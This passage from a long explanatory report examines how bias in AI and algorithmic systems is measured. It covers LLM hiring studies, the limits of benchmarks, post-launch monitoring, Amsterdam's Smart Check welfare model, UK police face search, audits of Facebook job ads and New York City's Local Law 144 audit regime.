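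Adding details about Meta widened the gap in interview rates between Black and white candidates from 2 to 11 percentage points for Mistral Small. The gap reached 6 to 9 points for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

Small changes to the prompt had large and unpredictable effects. Asking GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Reading the models' reasoning did not help find the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the name changed, and its explanations never mentioned race or sex.

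*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports a larger test with 14 models and 24,024 pairs of applications to US job postings. GPT-3.5, from 2023, gave white applicants 2.1 percentage points more callbacks than Black applicants. Of the 13 later models, seven favoured Black applicants by 0.6 to 3.0 points, and six showed no clear gap after correction for the number of tests. For GPT-5.4 Mini, released in March 2026, neither race nor sex made a detectable difference. The researchers describe the overall change as a reversal between generations, but they tested only one model from the earlier generation.

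Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gao and colleagues, whose prompts gave only basic facts about the job and employer, measured a racial gap of 0.4 points. Karvonen and Marks added the company description and found a gap at least 15 times as large. The CVs and instructions also differed, so the description may not account for the whole difference, but neither figure is a general measure of the model's racial bias.

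Even the direction of a bias can depend on the question. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models rated women as more qualified than men with identical CVs and were up to three times as likely to hire the women. But the models also recommended lower pay for women, in some cases about 89 cents for each dollar offered to a man. A test that covered only hiring would have suggested bias against men.

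### Changing the cue or the format

Testers must also choose how to signal a person's group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared first names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels such as "Black male". The study used 14.8 million prompts, according to a summary in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026). Different cues for the same group changed the models' responses in ways that only partly overlapped, and the apparent bias varied in size and direction.

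The format of the answer matters too. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found more bias when models compared two tweets than when they rated each one separately. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), researchers changed only the names on job applications, loan applications and emergency cases. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after they corrected for multiple tests. But switching between rating and ranking changed the results about as much as changing the names did. In hiring, the test could have detected an average shift of a quarter of a place in the ranking, so a small sample doesn't explain the lack of group differences there.

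*AgentFairBench* (2026) tested the actions of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks rather than just answer questions. Only 4 of 34 results remained significant after correction. The test detected a disparity the researchers planted, but they acknowledge that a larger sample might reveal more.

### Are the tests still useful as cheap screens?

Defenders of bias benchmarks can argue that a test is worth running even if it doesn't forecast harm, as long as it catches regressions, meaning faults that appear or return after an update. A standard test is quick, so a developer can repeat it on every new version of a model and investigate when the score gets worse. Bai and colleagues describe their association test as a "first indicator" of possible discrimination, and even Karvonen and Marks think existing benchmarks are useful for an initial assessment.

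Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues came close to testing this claim by repeatedly altering the same embeddings and checking whether bias in the applications changed too. Usually it did not change consistently. The defence is stronger when the test closely matches the task, as in the 2024 reanalysis of the pronoun program. But even with a correlation of 0.7, the test would rank two models in the wrong order a quarter of the time.

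A bias test used as a screen can raise false alarms or miss bias. False alarms are tolerable if checking them takes little work. Gemini 3.6 Flash's strong associations with surnames would have prompted a check of its decisions, which would have found almost nothing. Misses are more serious because a developer who sees a good score may stop looking. GPT-4 passed three standard tests before Bai and colleagues found bias in its decisions, and the models that Karvonen and Marks tested looked fair until the prompt described an employer.

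A test is also more likely to miss bias if developers have trained the model to avoid the kind of bias that the test covers. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback. The newer model described African Americans much more favourably when asked about them directly, and a test that names the group would have shown only this improvement. But the model's prejudice against African American English had not clearly changed.

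The evidence therefore supports using a benchmark to decide where to look more closely, but not to clear a model for release. Testing for a specific use can also be cheap, which weakens the cost argument for general benchmarks. Abdullah X collected 8,256 responses, most of them decisions about candidates, for about $3. An employer could run a matched-pair test with its own job advertisements, company description and shortlisting rules for a similar sum, although preparing realistic cases would take staff time. The test should vary the wording, the signs of group membership and the form of the answer so that the results don't depend on one version of the prompt.

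## What does monitoring after launch catch that earlier tests missed?

A test before launch measures one version of a system, with one cut-off, on one set of people. After launch, all three can change, and staff start acting on the system's results. Monitoring repeats the measurements on live cases to find gaps between groups that appear only in use.

### How a fair system becomes unfair

Distribution shift can open a gap in error rates between groups even if the model doesn't change. Suppose a model that picks benefit claims for investigation wrongly flags 30% of honest claimants who are self-employed and 10% of other honest claimants. When the agency tests it, 10% of the honest claimants in each of two groups are self-employed, so the model wrongly flags 12% of both. Then a factory closes, and many of its workers, mostly from group B, become self-employed. Once 40% of the honest claimants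 in group B are self-employed, the model wrongly flags 18% of them, compared with 12% in group A.

A new cut-off can also turn equal error rates for two groups into very unequal ones, because scores may have a different spread in each group.

Staff may also follow the system's advice unevenly. If a tool recommends 40% of each group for a loan, and loan officers accept 95% of its recommendations for group A and 75% for group B, they approve 38% of A and 30% of B. The impact ratio for the approvals is 0.79, although the ratio for the tool's recommendations is 1.

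Finally, a system's decisions shape the data that later versions learn from, creating what researchers call a feedback loop. Suppose 10% of claims in both groups contain an error, and the agency investigates 30% of group A's claims and 10% of group B's. It finds errors in 3% of all claims from A and 1% of those from B. If it treats every claim it did not investigate as correct and retrains the model on these records, the model learns that group A is three times as risky. The agency may then investigate group A even more, and the next records will appear to confirm that group A is riskier.

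### The monitoring loop

A typical loop has six steps:

1. Record each case, including the version of the model, the score, the cut-off, the recommendation and the decision that staff made.
2. Add the outcome when it becomes known, and the person's group if possible.
3. At fixed intervals, calculate the chosen measures for each subgroup, with margins of error.
4. Compare the results with limits set before launch.
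5. Investigate any breach, for example by rerunning the bias detection harness.
6. Change the cut-off, retrain the model or suspend it, and write down why.

Recording both the recommendation and the final decision shows whether a gap comes from the model or from the staff.

Many teams also check for distribution shift by comparing live cases with the training data. Galdon Clavell and colleagues warn that this comparison can mislead if the training data was unrepresentative, since the same people may be missing from both. They recommend a demographic benchmark, an outside estimate of each group's expected share of the people the system affects. For a hiring tool, this estimate might come from figures on the working population. If women make up 45% of workers in a field but only 20% of applicants, the employer's advertising may be the cause.

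Detecting a change takes time, even with a simple measure such as the selection rate. Suppose a tool selects 40% of applicants from each of two groups, and the rate for one group then falls to 34%. The team needs about 1,010 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, which takes about two months if 500 people from each group apply each month. For a subgroup with 20 applicants a month, detecting the same fall would take about two years, even in a comparison with a very large group.

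### When outcomes arrive late or not at all

Monitoring can measure selection rates as soon as a system starts making decisions, but it can measure error rates only once outcomes are known. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it has no outcomes for the people it turned down. Using an early sign of default, such as a missed payment in the first three months, shortens the wait, but that sign may predict default less accurately for some groups than for others.

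One way to address missing outcomes is to check a random sample of the people the system did not select. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 claims, and the agency finds errors in 60 of them. The agency then investigates a random 100 of the other 900 claims and finds four errors, which suggests about 36 in all 900. The estimated true positive rate is 60 / 96, or 63%. With only four errors in the sample, the number the model missed could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 90, so the true positive rate could be between 40% and 86%. Splitting the sample by group would make each estimate even less certain. The agency also has to investigate 96 people whose claims were correct. In return, it gets records that do not depend on which claims the model flagged, which helps to break the feedback loop.

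Another remedy is a shadow run, in which the model scores real cases but nobody acts on the scores. Experts can then check the cases without affecting the people in them.

### When nobody recorded people's groups

A team can ask people for their race or other attributes, but some will not answer, and those who do may differ from the rest. US lenders often estimate race instead, using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts with the racial mix of people who have a given surname, then adjusts this for where the person lives. Suppose half the people with a surname are Black and half are white. If a Black American is three times as likely as a white American to live in the person's neighbourhood, the odds that the person is Black rise from even to 3 to 1, or a 75% chance.

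The team can assign each person to their most likely group, or count each person partly in each group. With the second method, someone with a 75% chance of being Black and a 25% chance of being white counts as 0.75 in the Black group and 0.25 in the white group. Both methods can produce errors. In a hypothetical city, the north is 80% Black and 20% white, the south is 20% Black and 80% white, and both halves have the same population. The team knows only people's addresses.

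| What decides selection | Actual racial gap | Estimate, partial counting | Estimate, likeliest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| District only: 40% in the north, 60% in the south | 12 points | 12 points | 20 points |
| Race only: 40% of Black people, 60% of white people | 20 points | 7.2 points | 12 points |

Partial counting is exact when race makes no difference among people with the same address. If the system treats Black and white neighbours differently, which is the most important bias for monitoring to find, partial counting misses almost two thirds of the gap. Assigning each person to their most likely group overstates one gap and understates the other. Ramineni and colleagues' joined datasets had a similar weakness, with equal opportunity gaps that were off by up to 14.8 percentage points.

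### False alarms

If a monitor tests 20 subgroups at the 5% level and no real gaps exist, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, assuming the tests are independent. Running the same tests monthly would produce about 12 false alarms a year, and staff may learn to ignore them.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each subgroup's test then uses a 0.25% threshold, which brings the chance of any false alarm back to about 5%. However, each comparison needs about 1.9 times as many people to keep the same power. Alternatively, the team can treat a first alarm as provisional and repeat that test on the next batch of cases. This also brings the chance of any confirmed false alarm to about 5%, but if each test has 80% power, the team confirms only 64% of real gaps at the first attempt.

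### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam took unusual care to avoid bias when it built its welfare model, Smart Check, but the model still had problems when it went live. It was meant to take over the first screening of welfare applications, in which caseworkers choose which ones to send to investigators. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. The city wanted to investigate fewer applications and find errors in a larger share of those it investigated.

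The news organisations Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and Trouw obtained Amsterdam's welfare fraud model and its test results. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) gives their account of the project, which began in 2019. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 features, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out sex, nationality, age and postcode. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model gave each application a risk score and flagged those above 0.56. Its labels came from caseworkers' judgements, which the city admitted were partly subjective.

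The city chose to equalise the false positive share, which is the share of everyone in a group who is wrongly flagged. It reasoned that each group should bear the same burden of needless investigations. This measure is also easier to monitor because it requires outcomes only for the people the model flags.

| First version of the model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
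| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against people without Dutch nationality, and the last suggests bias against Dutch people.

In 2022, before using the model on anyone, the city did a form of shadow run in which the model scored applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than those with it, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city also ran the same test on its caseworkers,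 which few organisations do, and found the opposite bias, against women and Dutch nationals.

The city then reweighted the training data, giving more weight to Western applicants who had needed investigating and non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the rest. For example, if 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants had needed investigating, multiplying the 40 by 1.25 and the 60 by 0.83 would make both count as about 50. Nationality would then no longer predict who was labeled as needing investigation in the training data.

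After reweighting, the false positive share was almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants. But the city corrected only for nationality and had not looked at whether applicants had children. Lighthouse Reports found that the model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents, and that reweighting widened this gap. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that reweighting might leave bias against smaller groups, such as women with a migration background.

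### What the live pilot found

The city used the reweighted model to process nearly 1,600 applications in the spring and summer of 2023. The city had written in *Researchworthiness*, the model's public entry in the Algorithm Register, that Smart Check treated groups more equally than caseworkers did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

In the pilot, the bias reversed direction. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. Lighthouse Reports also found that investigations increased, while the share that turned up a problem was about the same as under caseworkers.

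The city gives a different account on openresearch.amsterdam, a city research site. It says the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. Privacy law kept the individual records closed, so Lighthouse Reports had to rely on totals that the city calculated. The city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results.

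The pilot was small enough to make "inconclusive" a reasonable description of at least one of the gaps. Suppose half the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, close to the first version's rates. A rate 22% higher for women would be a difference of 3.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of 3.6 points, so chance could explain it. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of the men, the difference would be 6.6 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

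Lighthouse Reports concludes that the extra investigations probably happened because the cut-off was too low for live applications, and that the city could have raised it. More than half of the training cases had the label "investigation-worthy", but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. A higher cut-off would not necessarily have removed the new bias, which is harder to explain. The bias may have reversed because applicants in 2023 differed from those in the earlier data, so a correction tuned to the old cases overshot on the new ones.

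Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023, and the city council later agreed. The pilot's manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted about 12 more months of testing, but said the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. The city estimated that the project had cost around €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, although its own test had found them biased too.

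The Participation Council, an advisory body that included welfare recipients the system would affect, had reached the same conclusion much earlier and called for an end to the experiment in March 2022. Its objection, which no bias test could have answered, was that processing so much personal data to catch a small number of irregular applications was disproportionate.

### Police face search in the UK

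UK police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. They run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. The face search dates from 2013, and the Home Office upgraded the algorithm in 2021. Officers must check each match above the similarity threshold by eye and look for other evidence.

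The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (December 2025) tested the algorithm with photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody images, balanced by sex and ethnic group. With no threshold, the algorithm put the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The laboratory also ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database, so any match was false.

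| Threshold | Right person found | False match, all searches | False match, white women | False match, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 3.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 14.9% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, a false match was almost 100 times as likely in a search for a Black woman as in one for a white woman. At 0.70 it was about five times as likely, but the gap had grown from 10 percentage points to 57. At 0.90 there were no false matches, but the algorithm found the right person less often for Black people (86.9%) than for white (91.3%) or Asian people (97.9%). A test at 0.90 that counted only false matches would have shown no difference between the groups.

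The laboratory did not correct for making many comparisons. If it had divided the 5% significance threshold by the dozen main tests it reported, the overall difference in false matches between men and women would no longer have been significant. The differences between ethnic groups and between Black women and Black men would still have been significant.

A false match mainly harms the person whose database photograph comes up, who usually belongs to the same group as the person in the search picture. The laboratory therefore calculated whose photographs would come up if searches followed the pattern of arrests. Black women accounted for about 1% of arrests in the groups studied but, at a threshold of 0.70, would make up 9% of the top-ranked false matches. White men accounted for 69% of arrests but would make up 29% of those false matches.

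These rates may not hold in live searches. The police database is about 100 times larger than the one in the test, which gives more chances for a false match, and security camera images are often worse than the volunteers' photographs. The police have not disclosed their threshold, but the Home Office says it finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, a threshold of about 0.80 or lower achieves that rate.

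### When officials knew

In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey used internal police documents to trace what happened before the report came out. Two more of the dates come from a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026) and from the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) by the ICO, the UK's data regulator.

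| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Home Office tests find more false matches for women and differences between ethnic groups |
| March 2024 | The laboratory gives the Home Office draft findings of possible bias |
| September 2024 | Police chiefs learn of the bias and order a higher threshold |
| October 2024 | Police chiefs reverse the order after complaints from forces |
| Late November 2025 | The data regulator learns of the bias |
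| December 2025 | The Home Office publishes the laboratory's report |

The police acknowledged in their documents that the higher threshold greatly reduced the bias. But the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, and forces complained that they were losing leads. In the laboratory's test, the software found the right person in 92% of searches even at a threshold of 0.90. So either many of the lost leads were false, or real police pictures score much lower than the volunteers' photographs. The police could have found out which by recording which leads turned out to be right.

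As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knew how many people they had questioned after a false match. Police were also using version 5.5 of the software when version 5.9 was available. The manufacturer told the trade site Biometric Update that later versions had much less bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*).

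The Home Office has bought a different algorithm, which showed no significant differences between groups at some settings in testing, and planned to trial it in early 2026. It also asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use the current system. In November 2026, the inspectors reported that the current system was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises Guardian coverage. Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, and some acted on matches without enough further checks. The Home Office had relied on human review to contain the bias, but that review was therefore unreliable in some cases. The same month, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced new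 safeguards and an independent watchdog.

### Early and late detection

Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, argues that one can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. Smart Check is a partial counterexample, because the city found a large bias in the shadow run, before the model had affected anyone. But the correction that followed looked successful, and the city discovered the reversal only when it used the model on new applicants. Because the city had planned a short pilot and measured wrongful flags by group, it stopped within months.

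However, a laboratory test using volunteers' photographs, not monitoring of live searches, revealed the police system's bias. The Home Office could have commissioned a similar test before the 2021 upgrade. Police forces ran more than half a million searches between 2018 and 2024, and the public learned of the laboratory's findings 21 months after the Home Office received them in draft.

The two organisations also responded differently once they knew about the bias. Smart Check's developers knew before the pilot that the city would cancel the project if they could not correct it. The police already had a threshold that greatly reduced the bias in their system, but they dropped it after a month because it produced fewer leads.

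## What do outside bias audits find, and what do they miss?

Amsterdam and the Home Office learned of bias from tests they ran or ordered. The people a system evaluates cannot run such tests and may not trust what a developer or employer reports about its own system. In a bias audit, someone other than the system's developer or user assesses group differences. What the audit can find depends on who starts it and how much of the system the auditor can see.

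In a commissioned audit, the company that sells or uses the system picks and pays the auditor and supplies the data. The auditor may see only the system's inputs and outputs. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, suggest giving auditors an online connection through which they can run any test without seeing the company's trade secrets. Some companies have allowed more access. The hiring-software firm pymetrics, for example, showed university researchers its source code. But people who audited hiring tools for New York employers told interviewers that they often struggled to get even the data they needed.

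A regulator may have the legal power to demand evidence; the head of New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, for example, can issue subpoenas, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). A regulator can also interview staff, ask for a demonstration of a tool and read its documentation. But it needs people who know what to ask for, and the department's then head told the city council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination (Mayuga, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

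Journalists, campaigners and researchers often investigate AI systems without the company's help. They can work from public records, as ProPublica did with COMPAS, or use the system as customers, the way Buolamwini and Gebru did with face analysis. They cannot see the code or the training data, but they, not the company, decide what to test.

### Facebook's job adverts

The campaign group Global Witness investigated Facebook by buying adverts for real jobs. It did not target them at men or women, so Facebook's software decided who saw them. Global Witness found that men made up 96% of the people who saw an advert for mechanics and 75% of those who saw one for pilots. Women made up 95% of those who saw an advert for nursery nurses and 77% for psychologists.

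If equal numbers of men and women could have seen the mechanics' advert, men were 24 times as likely to see it. The true figure depends on who was using Facebook at the time, which an outsider cannot measure well. But a mostly male audience could not explain all four results, because two of the adverts went mainly to women. The test could not show why the software distributed the adverts this way, or how many women would have applied to be mechanics if they had seen the advert.

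Global Witness found similar patterns in the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland and South Africa as well as the UK, according to a CNN report carried by KVIA. The findings led Dutch and French rights groups to file four complaints.

In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled against Meta, Facebook's owner. The Institute accepted that the research had established a presumption of indirect discrimination, according to the law firm Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*. Meta's Irish company, which manages Facebook adverts in Europe, then had to rebut the presumption and failed. This rule makes up for much of what outsiders cannot see, because they have to show that the outcome is unequal, and the company, which has the code and the data, has to explain it.

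France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, reached the same conclusion on 10 October 2025, ruling that the system indirectly discriminated against users by treating them differently because of their gender (HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*). It recommended that Meta make its job adverts non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to report what it had done, according to a news report on LexisNexis. Meta rejected the ruling in November (Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025)). To settle an earlier US case about housing adverts, Facebook had agreed to develop a new delivery system (MediaLaws). Outside evidence can therefore lead to a finding of discrimination, but the company still controls how the system is fixed.

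### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City relies on commissioned audits instead. Its Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The law applies only to tools that assess people who have already applied for a job or are up for promotion, so it would not have covered the Facebook adverts.

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) places the audit duty on employers and employment agencies, not on the vendors that build the tools. It covers jobs based at least partly at an office in the city, and remote jobs attached to one. The law and the rules that followed cover a tool only if the employer uses its output as the only factor, as the factor with the most weight, or to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

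An employer needs an audit if it gives a tool's score 40% of the weight in a decision and gives an interview and a written test 30% each. Another employer could use the same tool without an audit if it gave the score 30% and the other two factors 35% each, and never let the score overrule them, even though the tool may be just as biased.

The audit must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. It need not cover age, disability or pregnancy. For a tool that selects people or sorts them into categories, this is the usual ratio of selection rates. For a tool that gives scores, the formula is

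impact ratio = group's scoring rate / scoring rate of the highest-scoring group

The scoring rate is the share of a group that scores above the median of all applicants. In the city's example, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and 75% of Hispanic men but only 25% of Asian women score above the median. The impact ratio for Asian women is 25% divided by 75%, or 0.33.

An employer could publish that result and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, which has no pass mark. The city's guidance confirms that the law doesn't require any specific action, whatever the audit shows. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and a different city agency enforces them.

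The median is also an odd cutoff for measuring bias, since few employers interview half their applicants. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews the top 200 applicants and 140 are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 60 / 140, or 0.43. Gerchick and colleagues recommend reporting differences at every point in the range of scores.

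An employer may not use a tool whose latest audit is more than a year old. Before using a tool, the employer must post a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, each group's size, rate and impact ratio, and the number of people whose race or sex was unknown. It must also give applicants who live in the city ten working days' notice. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

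The auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, though the summary must still give the group's size and selection rate. Ratios for small groups are unreliable, but the exemption mostly affects Indigenous groups, whose ratios may never be published.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations, containing 116 separate audits of particular tools and jobs. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies, or roughly ten, had posted an audit, while an industry report found that more than 98% of them use software to track applicants. The 2% shows how little of the market the public can see, but it is not a compliance rate, because the law doesn't cover all such software.

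Of the 116 audits, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. These low ratios all involved race, or race and sex together, and none came from comparing men with women overall. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's. The other sets followed no clear pattern.

An earlier study seems to contradict this. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) counted 386 impact ratios in 13 different reports and found only nine below 0.8, or about 2%. Much of the difference comes from counting ratios instead of audits. A full audit contains 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and 14 for the combinations. If each had an independent 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, about 42% of audits would contain at least one that did. Some low ratios will be due to chance in small groups, so neither count measures the share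 of biased tools.

The data behind the ratios is often a bigger problem than the ratios themselves. The law normally requires records from real use of the tool, and 75% of the reports relied on them. But an auditor may pool records from several employers, and an employer may rely on the pooled result if it has never used the tool before or has contributed any amount of its own records.

Pooling data from several employers can hide a large gap at one of them. Suppose two employers use the same tool, and half the applicants at each are women. At the first, which has 9,000 applicants, the tool selects 40% of both men and women. At the second, which has 1,000 applicants and a higher cut-off for some jobs, it selects 40% of men and 20% of women. The pooled rates are 40% for men and 38% for women.

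| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large employer | 1,800 of 4,500 | 1,800 of 4,500 | 1.00 |
| Small employer | 200 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 0.50 |
| Pooled | 2,000 of 5,000 | 1,900 of 5,000 | 0.95 |

The small employer can post the ratio of 0.95. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data was in its audit. They also found identical results in reports from different employers, which pooling may explain. These identical results all came from one auditor, DCI Consulting Group, and nearly all concerned tools from the vendor HireVue.

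An auditor may use test data if there are too few real records for a "statistically significant" audit. The city has not defined "statistically significant", and its only requirement for test data is that the summary explain where it came from. Test data appeared in 16% of reports, and for another 9% the researchers could not tell what kind of data the auditor had used. Some auditors generated applicants' scores at random. Such an audit provides no information about the tool. Random scores are unrelated to group membership, so if the groups are large, the impact ratios will be close to 1 however biased the tool is.

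Many audits also lacked basic facts. The researchers could not find the date of first use, which the law requires, in 86% of audits, or the type of job in 62%. In 54%, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the city's formula because it compares each group with the one that does best. Those auditors had used a different comparison group.

### How missing people can hide a breach

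In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and in several audits these applicants outnumbered the rest. The city does not let auditors estimate the missing information, for example by guessing race from surnames and addresses. Auditors must leave these applicants out of the calculation and state how many they excluded.

Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far this could change the results. If x applicants are of unknown race, a group's true selection rate lies between two limits:

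selected / (applicants + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

Both limits assume that everyone missing belonged to the group, but the lower limit assumes that the tool rejected them all and the upper limit assumes that it selected them all.

Suppose an audit covers 1,000 applicants of known race. The tool selected 90 of the 200 Black applicants, or 45%, and 50% of the most-selected group, so the impact ratio is 0.90. Another 100 applicants did not state their race. In the worst case, all 100 were Black and rejected, so the selection rate for Black applicants is 90 / 300, or 30%, and the impact ratio is 0.60. In the best case, all 100 were Black and selected, so the rate is 190 / 300, or 63%, and the ratio is 1.27.

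Among audits that gave the number of missing people, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. This figure overstates the risk, because the same missing people cannot belong to every group at once. When the researchers assumed instead that the missing people had the same racial mix as everyone else, the share fell to 28%. In the example, 20 of the 100 would then be Black, and the lowest possible ratio would be 0.82, just above the four-fifths line.

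An auditor can narrow the range without guessing anyone's race, because the employer knows how many of the people with missing race data the tool selected. If it selected 40 of the 100, at most 60 of them could be both Black and rejected, so the lowest possible ratio rises from 0.60 to 0.69. The law does not require this calculation, but Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require it.

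### Employers that publish nothing

Wright and colleagues studied the law from a job seeker's point of view by having 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the use of a tool. Only 11 employers had posted both. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

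The other employers may not have broken the law. Some presumably do not use such tools, and others may have decided that theirs carries too little weight in the decision for the law to apply. Some may have sent notices by email, or posted an audit where the students could not find it. Outsiders cannot tell whether an employer that publishes nothing is breaking the law or is exempt from it, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance." When the researchers wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. One of the others said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

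Published audits may be unusually favourable. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below the four-fifths line. Several said clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down a report with impact ratios below 0.8 in two areas, though the employer may have stopped using the tool in New York.

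Employers have a financial reason not to publish their audit results. At $1,500 a day, a single violation that continues for a year can cost at most $547,500. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published ratio below 0.8 gives a claimant evidence.

### What happened when the state checked the city

The city depended on complaints to find violations, and it received few, probably because an applicant who gets a rejection email has no way of knowing whether a tool was involved or whether the law covered it.

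The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The state's auditors made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department responsible (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer (Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

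The department had also reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem. The state's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who did them, the data and methods, and whether employers had posted the results properly. The department had a formal procedure for such reviews and access to the city's technology office, but had used neither.

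Even the higher count covers only employers with published audits, because the 32 companies came from lists of such employers made by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. Nobody checked a comparable sample of employers that had published nothing, where the most serious violations would be.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. According to Timko and Schmidt, it accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. (Both work for DCI, which sells these audits and so gains from stricter enforcement.) The department agreed to strengthen its reviews of audits and to monitor whether employers renew them each year. It declined to study why complaints are so rare, set up a process for finding violations without them, or fully investigate the 17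 potential violations.

The department's approach may be changing. Since then, the city has given it a new head, Sam Levine, along with more money, more staff and a research and analytics division. In November 2026, WilmerHale advised companies to expect tougher enforcement and to list the hiring tools they use. The firm includes decisions made by algorithms among Levine's early priorities, but that does not yet show that audits have improved.

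### Can an auditor be independent of a paying client?

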